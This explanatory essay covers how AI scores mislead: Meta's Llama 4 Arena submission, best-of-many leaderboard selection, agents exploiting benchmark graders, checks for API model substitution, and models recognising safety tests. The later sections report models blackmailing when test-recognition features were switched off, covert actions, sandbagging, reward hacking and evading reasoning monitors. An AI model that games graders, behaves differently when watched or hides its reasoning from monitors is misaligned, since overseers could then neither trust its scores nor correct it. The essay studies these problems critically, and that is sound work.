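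Even a sound result for a narrow job may not last. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of AI hiring tools, and the result is valid for up to a year. Of the four models that Facchini audited in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. The replacement for one of the others, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also favoured elite founders. The gap between elite and other founders in how often they were funded grew from 7 to 33 points, while the gap in how much funded founders received shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone away. Facchini recommends that every answer identify the version of the model that produced it, and that a change of model trigger a new audit.

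## AI leaderboards and the Llama 4 submission

In April 2025 Meta publicised a high leaderboard score for its new language model, Llama 4 Maverick, but the version that earned it was not the one people could download.

### How votes become a rating

The leaderboard was Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena. Anyone can write a prompt on the website. Two models answer it side by side as "Model A" and "Model B", and the visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

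Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that sports rankings also use. It gives each AI model *i* a strength π_*i* and assumes that *i* beats *j* with probability

π_*i* / (π_*i* + π_*j*).

A model with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 three times in four. Arena's software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, then converts them to points on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a tenfold difference in strength is 400 points. A model that leads by 100 points should win about 64% of the time, and one that leads by 10 points about 51%.

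Even a small lead is valuable for marketing. Demis Hassabis of Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place on the leaderboard when he presented the model in May 2025, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설...기술 발전 아닌 '관심 끌기' 경쟁으로 변질됐다*. Arena became a company in April 2025, and investors soon valued it at $600 million.

### Two versions of Maverick

In its launch announcement, which Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, Meta reported that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 points. That put it second on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble*. Researchers then noticed Meta's disclosure that it had optimised this version for conversation and released a different one.

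Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, including the prompts, answers and votes. The answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and promised to update its own rules.

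Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experiments with many variants and that this one, optimised for chat, "also performs well on LM Arena", according to AiNews. The rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that readers couldn't tell from that label that the result didn't apply to the freely available model.

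When Arena tested the released version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time, so it wasn't a bad model. But someone who downloaded Maverick because of its second place would have got a model that voters liked much less.

The Llama 4 submission was staging in effect, because voters judged a model that the public couldn't use, although Meta partly disclosed the difference. If Meta had released the chatty version, the tuning would have been closer to gaming, because the score would still have been a poor guide to anything except how well the model pleased voters.

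### Private tests and a disputed study

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one submission. Arena let companies test unreleased models under code names, see the scores privately and publish only the best. The researchers collected contests from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested shortly before Llama 4 launched, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic labs. A model's answer about who made it can be wrong, so these counts are approximate.

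More than half of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their experience submitting models to it prompted the study. In *Our response*, Arena disputed several of their claims.

Arena disputes that big companies got special treatment. It says that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply, Arena promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one didn't make this clear. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested privately before it began experiments for the study. The option may have been open to everyone, but some developers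 probably didn't know about it.

The argument over data was partly about which models count as open. Arena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and gave the figure as 40.9%. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and other models with public weights 29.7%. These add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. The data was still very concentrated, with Google receiving an estimated 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%. On some days a single model from one of these companies took part in 34% of all contests, while no model from Reka, a start-up, ever exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is reasonable for a website, but it also gives the leading companies more prompts to learn from.

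Singh and colleagues measured how useful those prompts are by training three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with different proportions from Arena. They then compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using another language model as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time. The rate rose to 42.7% with 30% Arena data and to 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

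Arena is right that this doesn't show a 112% gain on the live leaderboard, where people vote on answers to new prompts. ArenaHard's rankings normally agree closely with Arena's, but that may not hold for models trained on Arena data. Still, 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, so training on past prompts probably does help on the live site, though nobody outside the companies has measured how much.

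### The best of 27

The sharpest dispute was about how much a company gains by testing many variants and publishing the best. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena answered that the result depended on how widely the simulated scores varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. This criticism is correct, and the simulation isn't good evidence for the size of the effect.

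Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model. Their scores will differ because visitors ask them different questions and vote differently. The standard error is the typical size of this random variation. Each copy has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true level, so the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772^27, or about 46%. On average, the best of the 27 will score about two standard errors too high.

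In Arena's ranking for 16–22 November 2026, as given in ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1527 points with a margin of ±10 after 4,262 votes. If this is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 5 points. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so the standard error would be about 10.5 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now collects for a test. The highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would then score about 21 points too high. In that week's ranking, 21 extra points would have lifted the model in tenth place to second.

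Arena estimates the gain at only 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The gain is smaller because each variant gets three times as many votes. The same arithmetic gives about 14 points, so Arena's figure is plausible.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference is just noise because the margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a company can exploit noise if it is allowed to discard the lower score. With margins this wide, picking the better of two identical copies raises the score by about 6 points on average. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that difference may be real, although the researchers chose to report the highest and lowest scores.

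The boost from lucky early votes shrinks as new votes come in. If Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes to the original 1,000, the original votes make up a third of the data and inflate the score by roughly 7 points instead of 21. If Arena counts only the fresh votes, the inflation disappears.

Repeated testing can also find a variant that really is better. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the random error does too. The measured scores will then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and the best of 27 will score about 28 points above the average. Half of the variance comes from true differences, so on average half of that lead is real, and a retest would show a lead of about 14 points. Arena is therefore right that testing helps developers identify their best models, if "best" means most likely to win votes.

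Selection by luck was probably a small part of the Llama 4 episode, since Arena had scored a different model from the one Meta released. It matters more when the top models have close scores. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM searched an older Arena dataset for the most influential votes. Removing 2 of the 57,477 votes changed which model came first, so first place was practically a tie. Random errors would rarely have such an effect, because the researchers had picked the two votes that would do the most damage.

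### What Arena changed

By April 2026, Arena required a company that wanted a score before releasing its model to confirm in writing that the tested version was identical to the one it would release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Arena also marks scores from private tests as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. It doesn't specify a number, whereas in 2025 it promised 2,000 fresh votes for models chosen from more than ten variants.

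The April rules let a company choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A few instructions can change a model's style without changing its weights. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently newer version of the rules, no longer includes this permission. Companies can still test multiple variants and receive the results privately.

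Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. If Arena published all 27 scores, a reader could judge how much of the winner's lead was luck. Companies understandably want to keep unreleased products secret, but Arena could publish the scores after the launch. A company could still compare variants elsewhere, for instance by paying its own voters, and submit only the winner to Arena. The winner's Arena score would at least come from new votes, so it would not include any luck from the earlier selection.

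The written promise would be easier to check if the company committed to one version before the first vote. It could give Arena the system prompt, other settings and a digest of the weights file, which would no longer match if anyone altered the file. If the weights are public, anyone could later check the download against the digest. Retesting the released model is simpler, and it exposed the gap in Maverick's case.

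Private questions are a stronger defence for benchmarks with fixed answers than for Arena, where visitors keep writing new prompts, but whoever holds the questions must keep them from the developer. ZDNet Korea reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to the problems and answers, except for a reserved set. Its o3 model scored 25.3% when no other model had passed 2%. Outsiders had good reason to want a test on questions that OpenAI had never seen, although none of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. Questions also stop being private once an evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's servers.

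### High scores without doing the task

Benchmarks for agents usually use a program, rather than people's votes, to check the result, such as whether the agent has fixed a bug. That program can be wrong too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a case in which a benchmark called τ-bench counted empty responses as successes.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that looks for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing the work. They tried it on ten popular benchmarks, covering tasks such as programming and using websites. On nine, it achieved near-perfect scores without solving a single task. It also reported 219 flaws. In many cases, the grading program ran where the agent could interfere with it, or accepted results that the agent could change. Some benchmarks left the answers where the agent could find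 them.

These results show what scores are possible, but they don't show that published scores are fake. However, Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developer claimed 81.4% on a benchmark of real software bugs. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from official fixes that the test had left accessible.

The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when the researchers ran their agent again, it often found new ones. The patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds of patching brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on two of them, although a more capable agent might still find new exploits. The other benchmarks need a redesign that properly separates the agent from the grader.

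Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for shortcuts in 2,385 records of agents' runs from 15 benchmarks. A language model judged whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it and whether doing so earned credit, and software checked that the evidence the model cited existed. They found evidence of shortcuts in 67.0% of the records from one science benchmark. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, it raised the score by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

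Not all of this was cheating in the ordinary sense. In one task, the agent had to design an efficient procedure for sorting numbers. It submitted a well-known published solution and got full marks. This may not have broken any rule, but the score was evidence that the agent could recall a solution rather than discover one.

Better-designed benchmarks seem to have much less of a problem. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, reports a review of all 2,912 runs on its leaderboard that set eight scores to zero for exploits. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 percentage points. The benchmark's grader runs separately and offline, with test inputs that the agent never sees. The paper acknowledges that a review can miss exploits. Benchmark designers could also run an agent that does nothing before they publish a test. This takes very little work and would have revealed that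 τ-bench gave credit for empty responses. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends publishing agents' actions and screenshots alongside the scores, so that others can check how an agent earned them.

### Checking which model answers

Even if Arena scores the right model, users may later get a different one. Most people and companies use large models through an API, an interface that sends prompts to a provider's servers and returns the answers. The provider can save money by secretly substituting a smaller model or a quantized copy, with weights rounded to save memory.

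Asking a model for its name doesn't verify which model a provider is running, because the provider can tell it what to say. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several better methods in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. According to earlier work they cite, software that recognises a model's writing style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time. But when they used it to distinguish four models from their own quantized copies, it was right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Benchmark scores barely differed either. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%.

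A more careful test compares the two distributions of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are by counting the positions where two of them have the same word or word fragment. If *A* is the average similarity between two answers from the API, *B* between two from the trusted copy, and *C* between one of each, the test calculates

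*A* + *B* − 2*C*.

This value should be close to zero if both sets come from the same model. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the value. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled results are as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

The test is cheap, but a provider can evade it by substituting only some of the answers. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, when a quantized copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would an honest one. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as a bank might alter its answers for a fairness audit. The auditor therefore needs prompts that look like ordinary use.

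Honest providers can cause false alarms too, because they run models on different hardware and with different settings, which can change the answers. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises several recent tests for comparing a service with only one configuration of the claimed model, which makes a legitimate change look like a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to tell legitimate changes from substitutions by calculating how surprising each answer would be from the claimed model. A change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, while occasional use of a substitute leaves a few unusual answers. Rival tests that allowed for the same range of honest settings couldn't detect a 10% substitution at all with 200 requests.

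Some APIs also report the probability the model assigned to each word. Comparing these probabilities with those from a trusted copy of the model is a more sensitive test, and Cai and colleagues consider it the strongest software method. But the provider can stop reporting them, and an outside auditor has no trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT-6.2 or Claude.

Secure hardware could work for closed models. Some processors have a protected area whose contents the machine's owner can't secretly change. The processor signs a statement identifying the software and weights it has loaded, and a user can check, without seeing the weights, that they match the version on the leaderboard. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with a small model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the system produced 2.9% less text per second, and the first word took 16% longer to appear.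 With a single request, it produced about 15% less text per second. The greater obstacle is that providers have to adopt the system and users have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require that trust. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It then proves mathematically that the committed weights generated a given answer to a given prompt. Anyone can verify the proof, which reveals nothing else about the weights. But Cai and colleagues say the method requires substantial computation for large models.

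Spot checks would reduce the number of proofs needed. The provider would commit to every answer as it sent it, and users would later demand proofs for a few answers picked at random. If the provider had substituted 10% of the answers, 50 random checks would catch at least one substitution with a probability of 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99%. Arena didn't need proofs for Maverick, because Meta had published the weights and Arena could test the released model itself.

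## Language models that recognise safety tests

Arena's voters judged a different version of Maverick from the one released. But an auditor can test exactly the model that a developer will release and still get a misleading result, because the model may infer that someone is testing it. This inference, called evaluation awareness, distorts the result only if it changes what the model does. A model can remark that a scenario looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway. Researchers therefore have to measure both whether a model recognises the test and whether that changes its behaviour.

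Most of the tests in this section concern alignment, or whether a system behaves as its makers intend. In a typical test, evaluators give an agent an ordinary task that includes a temptation or an obstacle, such as a file that seems to block the job but that the agent has been warned not to delete. They run the scenario many times and count how often the agent does the wrong thing.

### Remarks, questions and internal signals

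The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering or acting. It sometimes contains remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". Another language model can search thousands of runs for such remarks and count how often they occur.

Searching a model's reasoning for signs that it recognised a test finds only what the model wrote down, in words the searcher recognises. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model at different stages of its training. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whoever might be grading it, which the researchers noticed only after reading a lot of its reasoning by hand. It also used "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably,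 so it was often hard to tell whether it thought a scenario was a test. The researchers therefore count metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that lies outside the story of the scenario.

A fall in such remarks is hard to interpret. In one scenario, an agent has to record values that exceed a permitted threshold, and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Metagaming, or reasoning about the grader, appeared in 54.9% of runs late in one stage of o3's training but in only 2.7% with the released model, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about the grader.

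Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. They scored each model by how reliably it rated tests as more test-like than real conversations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall. On transcripts of agents at work, it scored 0.95 and human reviewers scored 0.996. On ordinary chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and the humans scored 0.81.

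All the models guessed "test" too often, but a model that does this can still get a high score if it gives the actual tests higher ratings than the other transcripts. A more serious problem is that the question is itself a clue, and some models reasoned that anyone who asked it was probably testing them. The method also measures only whether a model can sort transcripts when asked, and a model that can do so may never consider the matter while it is fixing someone's code.

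Researchers with white-box access can look for signs that a model recognises a test even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it. Anthropic did this in July 2026 with a scenario in which Claude works as an email assistant and learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. Earlier versions of Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but its internal activity contained patterns linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched those patterns off and reran the scenario, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, according to NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching*.

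This is better evidence than a remark, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it. But they could switch off only the patterns they had identified. A pattern for "fictional" may also serve other purposes in the model, so removing it could have disrupted the model's judgement more generally. Another common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's internal signals. A probe for evaluation awareness might detect formatting that is common in tests, even if that formatting doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

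### From o3 to GPT-6.2

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, first saw models remark on being tested and began to track how often it happened. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about this work, reports that Apollo found stronger signs of test awareness in o3. In a joint study that year, OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

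The same kind of training at least doubled evaluation awareness. When the researchers removed the remarks about testing from the model's reasoning, covert actions became more common again. Test recognition probably accounted for some of the roughly thirtyfold improvement, but it was unclear how much.

Evaluation awareness also rose without safety training. In an earlier stage of o3's training, which aimed only to make the model more capable and included no alignment scenarios, it rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's explanation is that reasoning about the grader helps with almost any graded task. For example, a model that considers which hidden checks its program will face is more likely to pass them, and the habit may carry over to tests of honesty. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a scenario where the length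 of the reasoning barely changed.

In June 2026 Neo Research found that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could tell when they were being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models recognised evaluations in some scenarios and changed their behaviour. The company thinks its models may be aware of tests more consistently than researchers can measure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also warns that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities.

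OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, wrote about being evaluated much more often than its predecessor. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, notes that Astra also reveals less in its reasoning than earlier models, so the true rate may be even higher. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised its section on "metagaming" to stress that it measured only the metagaming that the model put into words.

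In November, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported more signs of evaluation awareness in the model than in GPT-6 Astra. The card also reports that, in some tests, the new model is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Counting a model's remarks about being tested is therefore becoming a less reliable way to measure evaluation awareness.

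### Six models that did worse when tested

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models in an OpenAI test of whether agents respect warnings. All six succeeded less often in the test than in comparable production cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they know they're being tested.

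Hsu and Arnesen matched the test with production cases, which were real decisions that depended on a comparable distinction. These cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In both settings, an agent partway through a long task might encounter a warning, restriction or obstacle and have to decide how to respond. The gap is the difference in success rates between the two settings.

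The researchers describe the matching as approximate, so the gaps may have a more ordinary explanation. The test may contain harder cases, because evaluators tend to write scenarios in which the right choice is inconvenient. Failures may also be easier to overlook in a long real session than in a scenario built to produce them. Either problem would shift all six gaps in the same direction, so the agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it seems.

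But harder cases alone wouldn't explain why the gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models wrote that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in production.

Even the production figures are surprisingly high, since these agents were doing real work for users. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. The two studies used different models and methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Selection probably matters too, because Hsu and Arnesen deliberately looked at moments when an agent had to deal with something like a warning, which is when real work looks most like a test.

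### Guessing the wrong objective

The models succeeded 46.1% of the time overall. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the objective as respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they inferred the opposite, that the test was about resisting prompt injection.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent that reads it. A safe agent ignores them. But an injection and a genuine warning can look much alike, because both are text the agent finds during a job, containing instructions the user didn't give. Suppose an agent is clearing out old files and finds a note that reads "Payroll still uses this folder. Do not delete." If it mistakes the note for part of an injection test, it may delete the folder in order to pass.

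The 38.5-point difference between the two groups doesn't prove that the guess caused the failure. Some warnings are probably clearer than others, and a clear warning would make an agent more likely both to identify the objective and to obey. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated didn't significantly change its success rate. The rate rose substantially when they told it the correct objective and fell substantially when they told it an incorrect one.

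They conclude that awareness of a test doesn't necessarily change behaviour, while having an idea of its objective can. But the models already mentioned being evaluated in more than half of the original test cases, so telling them so may have added little. It might have a bigger effect on a model that suspected nothing. Telling an agent that a test measures respect for warnings also comes close to telling it to respect warnings. The result still shows how easily the score can change, but an objective that the model infers may have a weaker effect than one that the evaluator states.

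Needham and colleagues' study suggests how common wrong guesses might be. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet what a test was for and gave it a list of possible answers, it was right 84% of the time, or 93% if they first told it that the transcript came from an evaluation. With an open question and no hint, it was right only about half the time, and an agent in the middle of a task has no list to choose from. Newer models may guess better, but a test that resembles two kinds of test will still be ambiguous.

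### The same hint in other experiments

Other researchers have found that a hint that a model is being tested does change its behaviour. *WARP* tested six leading models on four benchmarks of prompt injection against web-browsing agents. It added a sentence saying that the task was an evaluation and, separately, a sentence of the same length about something else, to check that extra text alone wasn't responsible for the change.

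peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried something similar with two of Anthropic's models in a honeypot, a scenario that offers an easy way to cheat. The added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, still refused harmful requests from ordinary users. Its behaviour changed when the prompt said that someone would grade it and the grader was clearly visible.

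| Experiment | What the researchers told the model | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *WARP*, on the benchmark DoomArena | This is an evaluation | Attacks succeeded 10.9 points less often |
| peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 | This is a benchmark of behaviour | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% |
| peralice, Claude Fable 5.1 | The same | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% |
| Hsu and Arnesen | This is an evaluation | No significant change |
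| Hsu and Arnesen | The correct objective | Much more success |
| Hsu and Arnesen | An incorrect objective | Much less success |
| Anthropic, Hacker Opus | Someone will grade this | Did harmful things that it otherwise refused |

Most of these seemingly contradictory results fit the idea that a model acts on its guess about what earns a good grade. In the *WARP* benchmarks, a model is right to suspect an injection test, so the hint makes it look safer. In Hsu and Arnesen's test, the same suspicion is wrong and makes the model look less safe. Hacker Opus had learned in training that graders reward cheating. This interpretation combines separate experiments on different models, and nobody has yet tested it in a single experiment.

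The two Fable models show that the effect can appear from one version to the next. The drop from 57% to 53% could be chance, but the drop in the next version is too large for that. On peralice's own benchmark of such scenarios, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, it exploited the flaw. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, its threefold lead on the benchmark corresponded to little or no lead elsewhere, although a single ordinary task is weak evidence.

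### How much a score is worth

Apollo had early access to GPT-6 Astra and concluded that, given the model's evaluation awareness, "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment or misalignment. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same criticism to one of OpenAI's main results. OpenAI gave its models very hard security problems and left a flaw in the test software that let them get credit illegitimately. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use the flaw most of the time, and Astra never did. But Astra's reasoning discussed how it would be graded in at least half of the runs, and the post argues that the set-up was contrived and probably easy to recognise as a test.

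This criticism is strongest when, as with Volkswagen's emissions test, the test is easy to recognise and the desired behaviour is obvious. But this doesn't show that Astra would have taken the shortcut in production. Sol presumably had similar clues and took it anyway, so something changed between the two models. The change could have been better behaviour, a better guess about the grader, or both.

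OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* takes a broader view: awareness may lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in production. A little algebra shows when each happens. Let *t* be the share of test runs in which the model takes the situation for a test, and *p* the share of production cases in which it does. Let *g* be its success rate when it suspects a test and *h* its success rate when it doesn't. If suspicion is the only difference between the two settings, the test score minus the production score is

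(*t* − *p*) × (*g* − *h*).

The ranges that Hsu and Arnesen found have midpoints of roughly *t* = 70% and *p* = 14%. At those values, if suspicion lowers success from an invented 80% to 40%, the model will score 52% in the test and about 74% in production. If suspicion instead raises success from 80% to 95%, the test score will be about 8 points higher than the production score. The gap disappears if *g* equals *h*, because suspicion then has no effect. It also disappears if *t* equals *p*, even if both are high, as they would be for a model that always assumed it was being tested.

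A bad result isn't conclusive either. An agent that deletes the payroll folder in a test may have misread the exercise, and might have respected the same note in production. That is still a fault, because an agent in production can also mistake a real warning for a test, as the remarks in the Codex records suggest. But the test score would overstate how often the agent ignores such warnings in production.

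OpenAI defends its test as useful for comparing models, because those that scored better in it still tended to do better in production. That is reasonable, but the evidence covers only six models, all from one developer, and the gap between test score and production success rate varied by as much as 27 points. If one model scored 50% and had the smallest gap, while another scored 40% and had the largest, their success rates in production would be about 60% and 77%, so the test would have ranked them in the wrong order. A ranking is more trustworthy when the models' scores are far apart, or when the models suspect tests about equally often and make similar guesses. Models from different companies may differ in both how often they suspect tests and what they guess.

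A ranking also doesn't give an absolute level. A developer deciding whether an agent is safe enough to work unsupervised needs to know roughly how often it will ignore a warning, not just that its predecessor ignored more of them. A test with an unknown gap of 10 to 37 points is close to useless for that purpose, although it may work well for catching a new version that has suddenly become much worse.

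Of the three positions, OpenAI's claim that awareness can bias a result in either direction is the best supported, because it fits both Hsu and Arnesen's results and the experiments in which a hint made models behave better. Apollo's warning still applies to Astra, since nobody can correct a score for a bias of unknown size and direction. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has started to track the gap directly. That would let it estimate the bias for one kind of decision at a time, if the real decision is common enough to appear in production records.

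### Why realistic tests date

A more realistic test reduces *t*, the share of runs in which the model suspects anything. This shrinks the gap whether suspicion helps or hurts, so evaluators don't need to know what the model would have guessed. Known giveaways are often mundane. The models that Needham and colleagues tested pointed to formatting and made-up web pages, and some recognised well-known benchmarks by name. OpenAI also lists inconsistent responses from simulated tools, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Evaluators can fix many of these. According to Business Standard, Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure.

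Making tests more realistic helps only for a while, because each generation of models is better at spotting inconsistencies. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes replaying real conversations, but a model can still recognise the test if a simulated tool gives an odd answer.

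A test can also create the appearance of progress if newer models recognise it more often. Suppose two generations of a model both fail 5% of the time when they suspect a test and 20% of the time when they don't. The first suspects a test in 20% of runs, so it fails 17% of the time overall. The second suspects one in 70% of runs and fails 9.5% of the time. A system card could truthfully report that the failure rate has nearly halved. But if both models rarely suspect a test in production, they still fail close to 20% of the time there.

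thezvi makes a related argument about GPT-6.2, whose models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. He expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads a constant score as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That follows if awareness flatters the models. If it mostly leads them to guess wrong, as in Hsu and Arnesen's test, a constant score could just as well hide an improvement. Without a measured gap for these particular tests, the score alone can't settle it.

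Some scenarios are hard to make realistic. Evaluators most want to know what an agent would do with a rare opportunity to cause serious harm, but such opportunities are suspicious partly because they are rare. An engineer who found an unguarded safe full of cash in the office kitchen might also suspect a test. Spreading the clues over a longer task, with routine work in between, should help, but each run then costs more, so evaluators can do fewer of them.

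Evaluators also need to tell whether a test has become more realistic, and the most convenient measure is how often models say they suspect a test. Relying heavily on this measure is risky. If a developer tries many versions of a scenario and keeps the one that draws the fewest such remarks, it may have found the most realistic version or the one in which the model is most likely to leave its suspicion unstated. Training a model not to make these remarks would be worse. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against the written reasoning, or against a probe, may teach a model to avoid detection.

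An evaluator could adapt Hsu and Arnesen's intervention into an easier check that doesn't depend on the model's remarks. Each scenario would be run in three versions: as written, with the correct objective stated, and with a plausible wrong objective stated. If the success rate stayed near 60% in all three, the model's guesses about the objective would matter little. If it ranged from 25% to 85%, the evaluator should publish that range, because the original score would depend heavily on what the model guessed. The check needs only black-box access and about three times as many runs. It can't show which figure is closest to the rate in production, and the range is likely to be too wide, because a stated objective may affect a model more than its own guess would.

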